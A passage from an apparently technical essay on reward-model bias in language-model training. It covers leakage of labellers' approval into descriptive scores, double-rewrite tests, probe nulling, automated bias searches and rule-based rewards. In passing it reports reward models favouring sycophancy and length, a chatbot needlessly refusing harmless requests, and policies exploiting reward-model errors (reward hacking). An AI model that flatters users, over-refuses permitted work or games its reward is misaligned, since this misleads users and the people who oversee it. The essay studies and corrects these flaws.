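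| Training data | RewardBench | Its difficult chat questions | reWordBench | New pairs from UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 79.1 | 58.9 | 61.5 | 74.6 |
| RRM | 83.5 | 69.2 | 65.7 | 74.8 |
| Crome | 85.5 | 65.8 | 69.8 | 74.0 |

Crome made the model less sensitive to superficial changes that its training data had never included. It did worse than RRM on the difficult chat questions. Its accuracy on pairs like the original training data hardly changed, so a developer who tested only on such pairs would have seen little benefit.

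The method relies heavily on Gemini, which has to choose the right attributes, recognise a better answer, and change one attribute without disturbing the rest. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that rewrites often change other attributes too, as does the RATE paper, which describes a method for testing reward models. Making an answer clearer, for example, may also make it longer. The ties are meant to counteract such side effects, but the mathematical argument for the method assumes that changing a relevant attribute never changes an irrelevant one. In a version of the model that compares two answers directly, replacing Gemini with a weaker open model lowered accuracy from 87.8% to 85.2% on RewardBench and from 72.7% to 67.9% on reWordBench. The lower figures were still better than RRM's.

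Crome also aims at overall quality, so its attributes are all merits, and "better" means better in the language model's judgment. To train a descriptive head, a developer would have to change the instructions. One set of rewrites would add or remove moral advice, and the label would change accordingly. Another would change the response's politeness or clarity but keep the advice, and those pairs would be labelled as ties.

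Labelling two responses a tie when they are placed beside an unrelated prompt can teach the head something false. As in the mismatch test, the flight answer keeps its moral words whatever the prompt, so it shouldn't tie with an answer that has none. If a quality doesn't depend on the prompt, the developer should keep the original label when the prompt changes. The head then learns that a response can become useless and still have as much of the quality as before.

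### Editing the trained model

It may be possible to correct a reward model without training it again. Most reward models finish by adding up the network's numbers, h, each multiplied by its weight in w. Two recent methods work at this last step. They find a direction d in which h moves when an unwanted feature increases, and remove that direction's effect on the score. For a model of this kind, both methods amount to

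new w = w − s × (w·d / d·d) × d

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up, and s is the strength of the edit. With w = (2, 1), d = (0, 1) and s = 1, the new weights are (2, 0). If the quality moves h by (1, 0), it adds 2 to the score before and after the edit. If it moves h by (1, 1), its contribution drops from 3 to 2, because the quality and the unwanted feature share a direction.

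Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found the direction by comparing averages. For uncertainty, they averaged h over answers with the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" and over the same answers without them, then used the difference as d. Removing such a direction is called probe nulling.

In tests of five reward models, accuracy in preferring a correct answer to a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer expressed uncertainty. Nulling reduced this penalty in every model. After nulling, the models still preferred direct answers on questions where they had ranked the options correctly, and preferred hedged answers where they had ranked them incorrectly.

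To study the effect of length, the researchers used correct solutions to school mathematics problems and longer versions of the same solutions. An older model had favoured long answers, and nulling cut the correlation between its scores and length from 0.61 to 0.07 on a broader benchmark. Several newer models sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one, probably because their developers had tried to remove the preference for length. Nulling reduced this bias towards short answers too. In three of the five models, it also reduced the influence of an answer's position in a list.

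Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3% after nulling length, position or all three features, and didn't change after nulling uncertainty alone. Fein and colleagues accept a loss of less than five points, which is a generous limit.

The strength of the edit matters more than these averages suggest. In another test, the researchers measured the correlation between a model's preference for stated confidence and the correctness of its answers. Full-strength nulling raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for one model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for another, in which confidence had apparently carried useful information.

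Nulling didn't fix reward models' tendency to agree with the user. Even on questions that a reward model could answer correctly unaided, it favoured the user's wrong suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time. The researchers couldn't reduce this without also reducing agreement with correct suggestions or causing other harm. They also class sensitivity to the writing styles of particular language models as too complex for a simple edit. Approval may well be too complex as well, since people like responses for many reasons, some of which are real merits. A developer could test this by deriving d from matched polite and rude pairs and nulling it in the head for moral advice.

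Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, published in September, choose the direction and strength differently. They name seven attributes in advance: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging and sycophancy. A small additional network learns to measure each one from h, using simple measurements of the text and, for most attributes, rewrites that increase or decrease it. The edit direction is

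d = covariance of h with the measured attribute

calculated over ordinary responses. For each attribute, the method tries several strengths and rejects any that costs more than two percentage points of accuracy on 13,172 held-out preference pairs. From the rest, it picks the strength that changes the scores most. Given a new set of responses without labels, it then ranks the attributes by their influence on the scores and combines up to four edits, with the same two-point limit on the total loss.

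Across five reward models, average accuracy rose from 52.5% to 60.8% on the hard part of RM-Bench, from 67.0% to 73.9% on JudgeBiasBench, and from 32.8% to 50.8% on Arena-StyleConflict. The size of the gains depended on the choice of direction. When Liu and colleagues made single edits along the direction that the small network used to reconstruct an attribute, accuracy rose by about half a point on each benchmark, compared with 6 to 16 points when they used the covariance.

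The gain on Arena-StyleConflict is less impressive than it looks, because a model that always picked the shorter response would get every pair right. In each of the benchmark's 1,000 pairs, people preferred the shorter response and the longer one had at least as much formatting. The original models were therefore choosing the longer response about two-thirds of the time, and the edited ones about half the time. A fair test would include an equal number of pairs in which people preferred the longer response. The two-point limit gives some protection against overcorrection, because the held-out pairs weren't selected for this conflict.

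Some evidence also comes from training language models. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B against one of the reward models, once using the original version and once using the edited one. With the edited version, Qwen3-4B's answers averaged 285 words instead of 331, and another language model rated their quality at 4.53 out of 10 instead of 4.29.

A developer who uses this method on a descriptive head should apply the limit to accuracy on trusted descriptive labels. Liu and colleagues measure accuracy as agreement with people's preferences, so an edit that removed approval would appear to reduce accuracy, and the limit might forbid it. The covariance can also pick up real merits, just as subtracting an overall rating does. If longer answers in ordinary data are also more accurate, the direction for length will partly reflect the answers' accuracy.

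### When the data can't distinguish them

Suppose every training response with unrequested moral advice is disliked, and every response without it is liked. Write q = 1 if the advice is present and d = 1 if the response is disliked. Even if every label is correct, so that label = q, all of these models fit perfectly:

prediction = a × q + (1 − a) × d

The model detects advice when a = 1 and dislike when a = 0. The two settings give the same prediction for every training response because q and d are always equal in the training data. Their predictions differ only on a response such as the cocktail recipe with a kindly warning not to drive, where q = 1, d = 0 and the prediction is a.

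No training method can choose the right value of a from these data, so collecting more responses of the same kinds or changing the loss won't help. The problem remains even when the labels contain no leakage. Methods that use rewrites avoid it by adding data in which either the quality or approval changes while the other stays the same, or by using such data to find a direction. The developer needs good responses that have the unwelcome quality and bad responses that lack it.

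### A two-by-two design

The quality and approval usually overlap heavily but not completely. For example, a developer might sort 1,000 responses by whether they contain unrequested moral advice and whether an independent panel liked them, then add 200 responses to each of the two rare groups. The last column of the table gives labellers' average rating of the amount of advice.

| Response | Original number | Number after additions | Average label |
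|---|---|---|---|
| Advice, liked | 50 | 250 | 1.7 |
| Advice, disliked | 450 | 450 | 2.3 |
| No advice, liked | 450 | 450 | 0.2 |
| No advice, disliked | 50 | 250 | 0.8 |

In the original data, a model that labels a response "advice" whenever people dislike it is right 90% of the time. After the additions, it is right for 900 of 1,400 responses, or 64%, so training penalises the shortcut much more.

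Adding 400 responses to the original 1,000 reduces the correlation between advice and dislike from 0.80 to 0.29. For estimating their separate effects, N responses are about as informative as N × (1 − correlation²) responses in which the two are unrelated. The original set is therefore equivalent to 360 such responses, and the enlarged set to about 1,286, more than three times as many.

Balancing the groups makes the leakage easier to measure, but doesn't remove it from the labels. Within each kind of response, disliked examples score 0.6 higher for advice. If the panel's scores for liked and disliked responses are two standard deviations apart, λ is −0.6 / 2, or −0.3. Subtracting λe from the labels gives an average of 2.0 for both groups with advice and 0.5 for both groups without it, a difference of 1.5. In the original data, the raw averages would have differed by 1.98, because most of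 the responses with advice were also disliked. The calculation assumes that, within each kind, liked and disliked responses contain the same amount of advice. If people most dislike the responses with the longest advice, part of the 0.6 reflects a real difference in advice, and the developer should take λ from matched pairs instead.

Developers can find the rare responses in existing data or create them by rewriting other responses. Arena-StyleConflict's pairs come from a public collection of about 140,000 human preferences, which suggests that a large enough dataset will contain many rare responses. But training on these alone would teach the model the opposite shortcut, so the training data has to include the common groups too. Fein and colleagues' test of uncertainty covers all four groups by giving each question a correct and a wrong answer, each stated both directly and with hesitation.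 A developer can do the same for moral advice by writing one response with and without the advice, and giving each version both a polite and a rude opening. The panel should then confirm which of the four versions people like, because moral advice may still annoy them when the opening is polite.

Each group also needs variety. If all 250 liked responses with advice are warnings about drinking and driving, the model can learn to recognise mentions of alcohol. If one language model wrote all the additions and people wrote the rest, the model can learn to recognise who wrote a response. The developer should spread topics and writers across all four groups and reserve some topics for testing.

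## Checking what the trained model responds to

Developers usually test a reward model on labels they kept out of training. These can't reveal leakage, because the same kind of labeller answered the same question for both sets, so the test labels contain the same evaluation. They can even favour a contaminated model over a clean one. With λ at 0.6 and the variances from the earlier worked example, the correlations with the test labels would be

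for a model that learned q + 0.6e: √(1.36 / 1.61) = 0.92

for a model that learned only q: 1 / √1.61 = 0.79

A developer who chose the model with the better result would choose the one with the leakage. PrincipleBench has a related weakness because people like every quality it tests.

Changing one response and seeing how its score changes is more informative than comparing the scores of responses that have a quality with those of responses that lack it. The two groups usually differ in other ways, which could also explain a difference in scores.

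### Rewriting a response twice

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, developed a way to do this with a language model as the writer:

1. Start with responses already labelled as having or lacking the quality.
2. Ask the language model to reverse the quality in each response and change nothing else.
3. Ask it to reverse the quality again in its own rewrite.
4. Score the two rewrites, and subtract the score of the one without the quality from the score of the one with it.
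5. Average these differences over all the responses.

The second rewrite is necessary because language models also make changes that nobody requested. GPT-4o, for example, nearly always corrected typing errors. The original contains those errors, so comparing it with the first rewrite measures the effect of the corrections as well as the effect of the quality. Both rewrites contain them, so the effect of the corrections cancels when the developer compares the two rewrites.

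The scores below are invented. Suppose a head for moral advice also adds 0.5 for clumsy writing, because labellers disliked clumsy responses and marked them as preachier. The rewriter tidies the prose of every response it edits.

| Original response | Original score | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Effect of advice, original and first rewrite | Effect of advice, two rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
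| Advice, clumsy | 2.4 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| No advice, tidy | 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The average effect is 1.65 with one rewrite, which includes part of the penalty for clumsiness. With two rewrites, it is 1.4, which is the effect of the advice alone.

Reber and colleagues tested the method on whether a film review starts with a vowel, which shouldn't affect the score. They added typing errors only to reviews that started with a vowel. One review with errors in 30% of its words scored −7.6, and both of its rewrites scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points, while comparing the two rewrites gives an effect of zero. Across the dataset, the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero however many errors they added, but the estimates from one rewrite or none became steadily worse.

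On real reward models, simple comparisons of labelled responses gave much larger estimates than RATE of the effects of length, complexity and helpfulness. Reber and colleagues suggest that reward models' well-known tendency to score long answers higher may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. But they tested only a few models, and a later study using their method found this tendency in others.

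The mathematical argument for RATE relies on two assumptions: that the side effects of rewriting don't depend on its direction, and that they add the same amount to the score whether or not the response has the quality. The first is doubtful for moral advice, since adding advice makes a response longer and removing it makes it shorter. The developer can reduce this problem by asking for rewrites that replace the advice with two neutral sentences, for example about luggage.

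The method also needs a quality that the response could sensibly have. When GPT-4o had to change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes and then change it back, it produced a question about whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size". Reber and colleagues judged the quality of the rewrites by reading them, which they acknowledge is subjective.

### Where models and people disagree

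In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used RATE's double rewrites to isolate five features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. For each feature, they wrote or collected 100 questions and made a pair of answers to each, one with more of the feature than the other. Three people judged every pair, and the majority verdict became the standard.

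The researchers tested four open reward models trained on the same 80,000 preference pairs. On average, the models disagreed with the majority on 39.4% of the pairs; a coin toss would disagree on about 50%. They did worst on jargon and vagueness, with more than 50% disagreement, and best on lists, with 12.6%. The models chose the longer answer 60.1% of the time, and people chose it 33.7%. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%.

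A model can also favour a feature about as often as people do, but in the wrong cases. The reward models and people favoured sycophantic answers at similar rates but disagreed on 40.6% of the individual pairs. Some of this disagreement is probably noise, because three judgments don't establish a preference very firmly.

Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the training pairs to find out where the models' preferences came from. The table covers only pairs in which one response had the feature and the other didn't or, for length, one response was longer. The figures for length, sycophancy and vagueness are calculated from the counts they report.

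| Feature | How often the preferred response was the one with the feature |
|---|---|
| List formatting | 65.5% |
| Jargon | 54.4% |
| Sycophancy | 47% |
| Greater length | 46% |
| Vagueness | 4% |

Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that training magnifies small imbalances in the data. That could explain the results for jargon, but not why the models favoured long answers and vague ones, since the training labels leaned slightly against length and heavily against vagueness. These preferences may have come from other features that go with length or vagueness, such as covering many points, or from the language models the reward models were built on. The study doesn't establish the cause, so a developer can't assume that balanced training labels will produce a model without the bias.

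The remedy was to train the models further on new pairs. GPT-4o rewrote rejected responses to add an unwanted feature, and the models learned to prefer the response that had been chosen to the rewritten one. Disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy, apparently because the models hadn't favoured these features more than people did and the training pushed them too far against the features. A developer should therefore check that a model favours a feature more than people do before training against it.

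Scores on RewardBench hardly changed throughout. A developer who relied on it would have noticed neither the original biases nor their reduction.

### Searching for unexpected influences

A test of five features can't show what else the reward model responds to. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (February 2026), Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy automated the search for biases. They define an attribute as a description of a feature of a text, together with a yes/no classifier that decides whether a given text has it. An attribute counts as a bias if adding it raises the reward model's score on average while a language-model judge prefers the version without it more often than not.

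The search covers one topic at a time, such as requests for opinions on politicians:

1. Six open language models answer prompts on the topic, and the reward model scores the answers.
2. A language model reads the scored answers and proposes attributes that are more common in the high-scoring ones.
3. Another language model adds each attribute to existing answers. The reward model scores both versions, and the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, picks the better one.
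4. The program keeps the attributes that combine the largest rise in reward with the lowest approval from the judge, and a language model suggests four variations on each.
5. After several rounds of testing and variation, the researchers check the remaining attributes on new prompts with three different rewriting models. They then discard by hand any that people wouldn't find undesirable.

They applied this to Skywork-V2-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2 at the time. The search produced 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics, and 10 of them passed the statistical tests for both the reward model and the judge on unseen prompts.

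The strangest attribute was three spaces between words. In answers about politics, this raised the score by 1.0 to 1.3 points, depending on the rewriter, although the judge almost never preferred it. In workplace emails, it lowered the score by 3.7 points. The program started from "contains minor spelling or typographical errors", which lowers the score, and reached triple spacing through two intermediate attributes. A more worrying finding was that when users asked about events that hadn't happened, adding an uncited quotation from a named official raised the score by 1.1 to 1.3 points.

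The search can't find a bias that the judge shares, because the judge would prefer the response with the attribute and the program would discard the attribute. The final check by hand only removes false discoveries, so it can't recover a bias the search missed. Wang and colleagues expect the choice of judge to matter little, because the biases they found are plainly undesirable. But a judge could share even an undesirable bias. In the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues, three commercial language models used as judges chose sycophantic answers about 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Those models were older than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which may do better.

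The definition also excludes harmless padding. Ending a programming answer with "Hope this helps!" raised its score by about 0.9, but the judge was indifferent, so it didn't count as a bias. The final list does include suggesting that users upset by a conspiracy theory speak to a mental health professional, because the judge disliked it, though some people would welcome the suggestion.

The rewrites are a further weakness. To save money, the researchers compared each rewritten answer with the original, without RATE's correction for side effects. For long bullet points in answers about TikTok, the three rewriters produced score increases of 6.4, 0.3 and 1.0. Using several rewriters exposed the problem, and long bullet points failed the final test as a candidate.

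Looking at a reward model's choices and guessing the reason is even less reliable. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o why a reward model had scored one response above another. They checked each reason by adding the behaviour it named to the lower-scoring response and removing it from the higher-scoring one. The scores moved as predicted in both directions for only 35 to 38% of GPT-4o's reasons, depending on the reward model. Smaller models trained on the results of such checks reached 38 to 48%. Some failures may be due to faulty rewrites, but even a plausible explanation needs testing.

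A developer can adapt the search to a head for moral advice by asking the judge "Which contains more unrequested moral advice?" instead of "Which response is better?" The search would then look for attributes that raise the head's score even when the judge finds no difference in advice. The judge's general preferences would affect its answers less, but a halo effect may still bias them, so people should check a sample.

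### A two-way test for one head

An attribute head should respond to its quality and to nothing else, so a test has to check both. In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) ran this kind of test on language models that score texts. They damaged good texts in 18 ways, such as adding spelling mistakes or deleting sentences, with each change intended to affect only certain criteria. Scores on those criteria should fall and the others should stay the same. Even GPT-4, the best model they tested, confused the criteria, though much stronger models have appeared since.

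To test the moral advice head, the developer makes one set of pairs that differ in the amount of advice while approval stays the same, and other sets that differ in approval with the amount of advice held constant. An independent panel rates how much it likes each version. The developer should count the advice directly, because the training labels may reflect the labellers' evaluations.

Holding approval fixed takes care, because people often like a response less once it contains moral advice. RATE's second rewrite doesn't correct for this, since the advice itself lowers approval. One solution is to write extra pairs and keep a set in which the panel likes the two versions equally on average.

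The next table shows invented results from 100 pairs of each kind, on topics the developer kept out of training. Advice is scored on the 0-to-4 scale from earlier, where one point equals one standard deviation among ordinary responses. The panel's liking is in standard deviations.

| Difference between the two versions | Change in advice | Change in liking | Change in the head's score |
|---|---|---|---|
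| Two sentences of advice instead of two neutral ones | +1 | 0 | +0.90 |
| Polite opening instead of a rude one | 0 | +1.2 | −0.36 |
| Clear writing instead of clumsy writing | 0 | +0.8 | −0.08 |
| Advice most people agree with instead of advice most reject | 0 | +1.0 | −0.45 |

The head does respond to advice. To see how much it responds to approval by comparison, divide one effect by the other:

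leakage ratio = change in score per standard deviation of liking / change in score per standard deviation of advice

For politeness, the change per standard deviation of liking is −0.36 / 1.2 = −0.30, so the ratio is −0.30 / 0.90, or −0.33. The ratio is −0.11 for clear writing and −0.50 for agreement. It estimates λ as the model has learned it. The ratio also works for a Bradley-Terry head, whose scores have no natural unit, because the unit cancels.

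One possible rule is that a head passes if its score clearly rises with the quality and if, for every kind of change in approval, the whole 95% confidence interval for the ratio lies between −0.2 and 0.2. Suppose the score changes vary between pairs with a standard deviation of 0.5. The results are then:

| Change in approval | Ratio | 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness | −0.33 | −0.43 to −0.24 | Fail |
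| Clear writing | −0.11 | −0.25 to 0.03 | Undecided |
| Agreement | −0.50 | −0.62 to −0.38 | Fail |

With about 400 pairs for clear writing, the interval would be roughly half as wide, and the same ratio would pass. The head as a whole fails because labellers' agreement with the advice affects its score half as much as the amount of advice does. Averaging the three ratios would give −0.31 and hide this effect.

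The limit of 0.2 is arbitrary. No experiment shows that a head is safe below it and unsafe above it, so a developer should choose the limit by working out what it allows. If the developer again selects responses two standard deviations below average on the head's score, and the quality and approval are unrelated, those responses will be better liked than average by

2 × ratio / √(1 + ratio²), ignoring the ratio's sign

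This comes to 0.20 standard deviations for a ratio of 0.1, 0.39 for a ratio of 0.2 and 0.89 for a ratio of 0.5. A developer who only wants to flag responses for a person to read might accept a ratio of 0.2, while one who will train a language model on the score should probably be stricter. Either developer should set the limit before seeing the results.

An automated search can find more kinds of approval to vary, and a second writer can make some of the pairs in case the first writer's habits affect the score. The developer should also check the individual pairs, because a head that penalises rudeness in travel answers and rewards it in medical ones can still have an average score difference near zero.

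The developer should rerun the whole test on new pairs after any correction, such as Fein and colleagues' probe nulling. The ratio may not improve if the correction has also weakened the head's response to advice.

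## Turning descriptive scores into a reward

To use a score for unrequested moral advice in training a language model, the developer has to give the score a weight that either rewards or penalises the advice. Even a perfectly accurate score doesn't settle which. Suppose the reward is the correctness score minus a penalty for unrequested moral advice. If response A scores 0.9 for correctness and contains such advice, while response B scores 0.8 and contains none, B gets the higher reward when the penalty is greater than 0.1.

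| Penalty | Reward for A | Reward for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.80 | A |
| 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.80 | B |

Two developers can agree on every score and still choose different responses, because one minds the advice more. The responses tie at a penalty of 0.1, so the penalty measures how much correctness a developer would give up to avoid the advice. Evaluation belongs in the penalty because other people can read the number and object to it, and a developer can change it without new labels.

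The penalty must also suit the scale of the other scores. The best reward model that Wang and colleagues trained for *HelpSteer2-Preference* gave RewardBench's responses scores from −33.5 to 2.7. On that scale, a penalty of 0.2 would rarely change which response scores highest. Dividing each score by its standard deviation makes the weights easier to compare.

### Choosing the weights

A developer can set the weights by hand, which works well for a policy they have already settled. But few people know offhand whether two sentences of moral advice should lower the reward by 0.05 or 0.2.

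Another way is to fit the weights to people's choices, using the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A chosen over B) = σ(sum of weight × difference in score)

Suppose people choose the more correct of two responses 60% of the time when it scores 0.1 higher for correctness and nothing else differs. The weight for correctness is then log(0.6 / 0.4) / 0.1, or 4.05. If they choose the version without moral advice 69% of the time, the weight for advice is −log(0.69 / 0.31), or −0.80. Dividing 0.80 by 4.05 gives a penalty of about 0.2 on the correctness scale, so B gets the higher reward. These weights are averages, which can hide differences in people's priorities like those in PRISM.

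The weights can also vary by prompt. A developer might penalise moral advice heavily in answers about travel but not at all when someone's life is at risk. ArmoRM's extra network learns these variations from preferences, while a developer who writes them by hand has to sort requests into types first.

### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

OpenAI's *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) combines written rules with fitted weights. The method was meant to make a chatbot refuse dangerous requests politely without refusing harmless ones. A language model, the grader, judged whether statements about each response, called propositions, were true or false. A policy specified how the chatbot should respond to each type of request. Requests for criminal advice got a brief "hard" refusal, users who wanted to harm themselves got a sympathetic "soft" refusal, and harmless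 requests got an answer.

| Proposition about the response | Hard refusal | Soft refusal | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encourages the user to seek professional help | Undesired | Required | Fitted weight only |
| States that it can't comply | Required | Desired | Fitted weight only |
| Criticises the user's request or values | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Fitted weight only |
| Refers to a policy, law or ethical code | Undesired | Undesired | Undesired |

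The same described quality can be good or bad depending on the request. Encouraging the user to seek professional help is required when replying to somebody in distress, but it is a fault when refusing to write malware. Mu and colleagues even define "helpful" descriptively, so accurate steps for building a bomb count as helpful.

They fitted the weights in four steps:

1. The grader's probability that each proposition is true becomes a feature. Multiplying the probabilities of related propositions gives five more features, such as the probability that the whole response is "ideal".
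2. A language model writes four responses to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that it should refuse, these are one ideal refusal, two refusals with faults such as a judgmental tone, and one response with disallowed content.
3. The written rules rank the four responses.
4. A program adjusts the weights until the rewards follow that ranking as closely as possible.

The reward and the loss are

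reward = score from an ordinary helpfulness reward model + sum of weight × feature

loss = max(0, 1 + reward of the worse response − reward of the better one)

If the better response scores 2.0 and the worse one 1.6, the loss is 0.6. The loss is zero when the better response leads by at least 1. Each type of request has only 18 to 23 features, so fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per type were enough for a low error rate.

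The researchers labelled 518 responses by hand and revised the grader's instructions until its answers matched their labels. The largest grader was right 93.6% of the time on average, and the smallest 43.8%. The largest was least accurate at judging whether a response was complete and accurate (82.9%) and most accurate at identifying threatening language (99.6%).

The next table compares three large chatbots that differed mainly in their safety training. The first two columns show the judgments of researchers who knew the policy but not which chatbot had written each response. The last column shows results from Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, which checked responses to unsafe prompts from real users.

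| Safety training | No disallowed content | Harmless requests not refused | Safe according to Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 98.1% | 85.7% |
| Human ratings | 100.0% | 84.7% | 98.8% |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 95.2% |

Training with rule-based rewards produced a slightly less safe chatbot than training with human ratings, but avoided most of the needless refusals. The comparison also reflects flaws in the human data, not only the use of descriptions and weights. The first chatbot trained on human ratings had refused every harmless request in the test, because the data contained too few examples of refusals with low ratings. The researchers added such examples, and further repairs might have narrowed the gap. Some human raters had also favoured responses with an American suicide hotline number, which is no use to people elsewhere.

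The size of a weight matters as well as its sign. Mu and colleagues also tried weights set by hand, from 1 for an ideal response to −1 for disallowed content. With a medium-sized chatbot, only 2.9% of refusals had the ideal style, compared with 76.7% with fitted weights. Multiplying the hand-set weights by ten raised this to 67.5%. The chatbot was then safer than with the fitted weights, but it refused 12.3% of harmless requests instead of 6.3%. (Two column headings in the paper's results appear to be swapped, so the figures for refusals follow its text.)

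The experiment shows that a developer can change a chatbot's behaviour by attaching values to descriptions, but not that the descriptions were free of evaluation. The researchers called one proposition "judgmental", a thick term (it both describes and evaluates), and didn't test whether the grader applied it more readily to refusals it would rate as bad.

### What ratings explain of people's choices

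Fitted weights can work only if the descriptions account for people's choices. *HelpSteer2-Preference* reports a correlation of 0.90 between preferences and differences in helpfulness, so helpfulness accounts for about 81% of the variance in preferences. This is weak evidence that descriptions can do the same, because helpfulness is close to an overall verdict and the same annotators gave both the helpfulness scores and the preferences.

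A reward model trained on helpfulness alone scored 93.0% on RewardBench, and one trained on all five attributes scored 92.4%. Wang and colleagues had chosen the second model's five weights by trying values from −1 to 1 and keeping those that worked best on RewardBench itself, which should have favoured that model. The four extra attributes apparently did not help predict preferences, perhaps because correctness and helpfulness were almost the same measurement.

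Annotators also explained their choices in writing. A language model checked 6,618 of these explanations for the five attributes and 24 other qualities, some of which appear on the right.

| Rated attribute | Explanations that mention it | Other quality | Explanations that mention it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 77.5% | Informative | 63.7% |
| Correctness | 61.4% | Well written | 38.0% |
| Coherence | 30.3% | Relevant | 36.7% |
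| Verbosity | 23.6% | Rigorous | 22.3% |
| Complexity | 8.0% | Engaging | 2.7% |

Most of the other qualities that annotators cited are similar to the five. Only 5.9% of explanations mentioned style, such as being friendly, funny or persuasive, and 1.4% mentioned agreement with the user or a match with the prompt's style. Wang and colleagues conclude that their guidelines kept annotators focused on substance. But the guidelines told annotators to rank responses by instruction following, correctness, formatting and clarity, in that order, so those were the natural reasons to write down. Nisbett and Wilson's students didn't notice how their liking had influenced them, and an annotator who prefers an answer because it is friendly may likewise say they chose it for its accuracy.

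The explanations are still an easy way to find missing criteria. For example, 13.3% mentioned how well a response supported its claims, which is not one of the five attributes.

### Training attributes and preferences together

The model that Zhang and colleagues trained on preferences and attributes together can supply three rewards: the preference head's score, the plain average of the attribute heads, or the average of those two. They prove that, under certain assumptions,

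average attribute score ≥ c × preference score − ε

where c and ε are constants. They infer that a response with a high preference score must also have reasonably good attributes, so a developer could use the preference head alone.

The guarantee is informative only if ε is small. The proof assumes that the features are bounded, so both scores are bounded too, and a large enough ε makes the inequality true for any two heads. Even with a small ε, a higher preference score raises only the minimum for the attribute average. If A's average must be at least 0.5 and B's at least 0.3, B's could still be higher than A's.

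The experiments are better evidence that joint training helps. The researchers tested for reward hacking, in which a language model gets high scores by exploiting the reward model's mistakes. They had reward models pick the best of up to 405 answers, then scored the picks with a separate, larger reward model. In one setting, an ordinary preference model's picks got worse as the number of answers grew, while the joint model's kept improving. Joint training also raised the preference head's RewardBench score from 64.2% to 71.0% with a 2-billion-parameter model and 40,000 preference pairs.

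But the larger model had learned from preferences too, so these results are about predicting what people like. Taking a plain average is also a value judgment. When the attributes include verbosity, as in HelpSteer2, a plain average rewards longer answers as much as more correct ones. For their strongest models, Zhang and colleagues instead used preferences to train a network that sets the weights.

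### Weighting criteria by entropy

Entropy measures how evenly scores are spread over the possible values:

H = −sum of p log p

where p is the share of responses with each score. If half the responses pass a yes/no criterion, H is 0.69. If 95% pass, H is 0.20. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, give criteria with lower entropy more weight:

weight = e^(−H/2) / sum of e^(−H/2) over all criteria

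With just these two criteria, the weights would be 0.44 and 0.56.

Li and colleagues had a language model rate about 70,000 pairs of responses on ten safety rules, such as avoiding stereotypes. Rules whose ratings had higher entropy tended to agree less often with people's preferences. The correlation was −0.84 in one dataset and −0.96 in another, each calculated from only ten rules. The next table gives accuracy on RewardBench's safety tasks for the same multi-head model with different weights.

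| Weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One rule chosen at random | 76.4% |
| Random | 84.2% |
| Equal | 85.5% |
| Set for each prompt by a small network | 86.0% |
| Based on entropy | 88.5% |

Most of the gain from entropy weights over equal weights came from one of the five tasks, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%. With another base model, entropy weights scored 83.1%, random weights 80.6% and equal weights 77.7%, so equal weights were a weak baseline there.

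The method is a poor choice for descriptive criteria. Suppose one response in every pair contains an insult and people always choose the other. The criterion "contains no insult" then predicts every choice, but because half the responses pass, it has the highest entropy a yes/no criterion can have. A criterion that every response passes has zero entropy and gets the most weight, although it can't distinguish any two responses. The supporting theorem avoids this problem by assuming that a high-entropy rule can't tell better responses from worse ones.

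All the weights are also positive, so somebody has to decide in advance whether each criterion should raise or lower the reward. Li and colleagues' rules already specify what a response should do, but a score for the amount of moral advice doesn't specify whether more is better. Entropy can at most suggest which scores are unreliable, so the developer still has to decide how to value the qualities they measure.

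### Counting approval several times

Leakage that looks tolerable in each head can become serious when a developer adds the heads together. If each head measures q + λe, the total weight on approval is

sum of weight × λ

The weight usually has the same sign as λ, positive for flattering criteria and negative for unflattering ones. Their product is then positive in both cases, so the leaks add up instead of cancelling.

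| Head | Weight | λ | Weight on approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Clarity | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Completeness | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Preachiness | −0.5 | −0.6 | 0.3 |
| Total | | | 1.3 |

Approval now counts for more than correctness, although the developer never gave it a weight. If the qualities and the evaluation are unrelated and each has a variance of 1, responses that score two standard deviations above average on this reward are 0.90 standard deviations more correct than average and 1.17 better liked. With clean heads, they would be 1.11 more correct and no better liked. Adding the score of an ordinary preference model, as OpenAI's method does, would increase approval's weight further. A developer can calculate the total weight on approval from the leakage ratios in the previous section before training on the reward.

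Fitting the weights to preferences can make matters worse. Suppose people don't care at all whether a response contains moral advice, but the advice head has learned q − 0.6e. The line that best predicts approval from this head has a slope of

−0.6 / (1 + 0.6²) = −0.44

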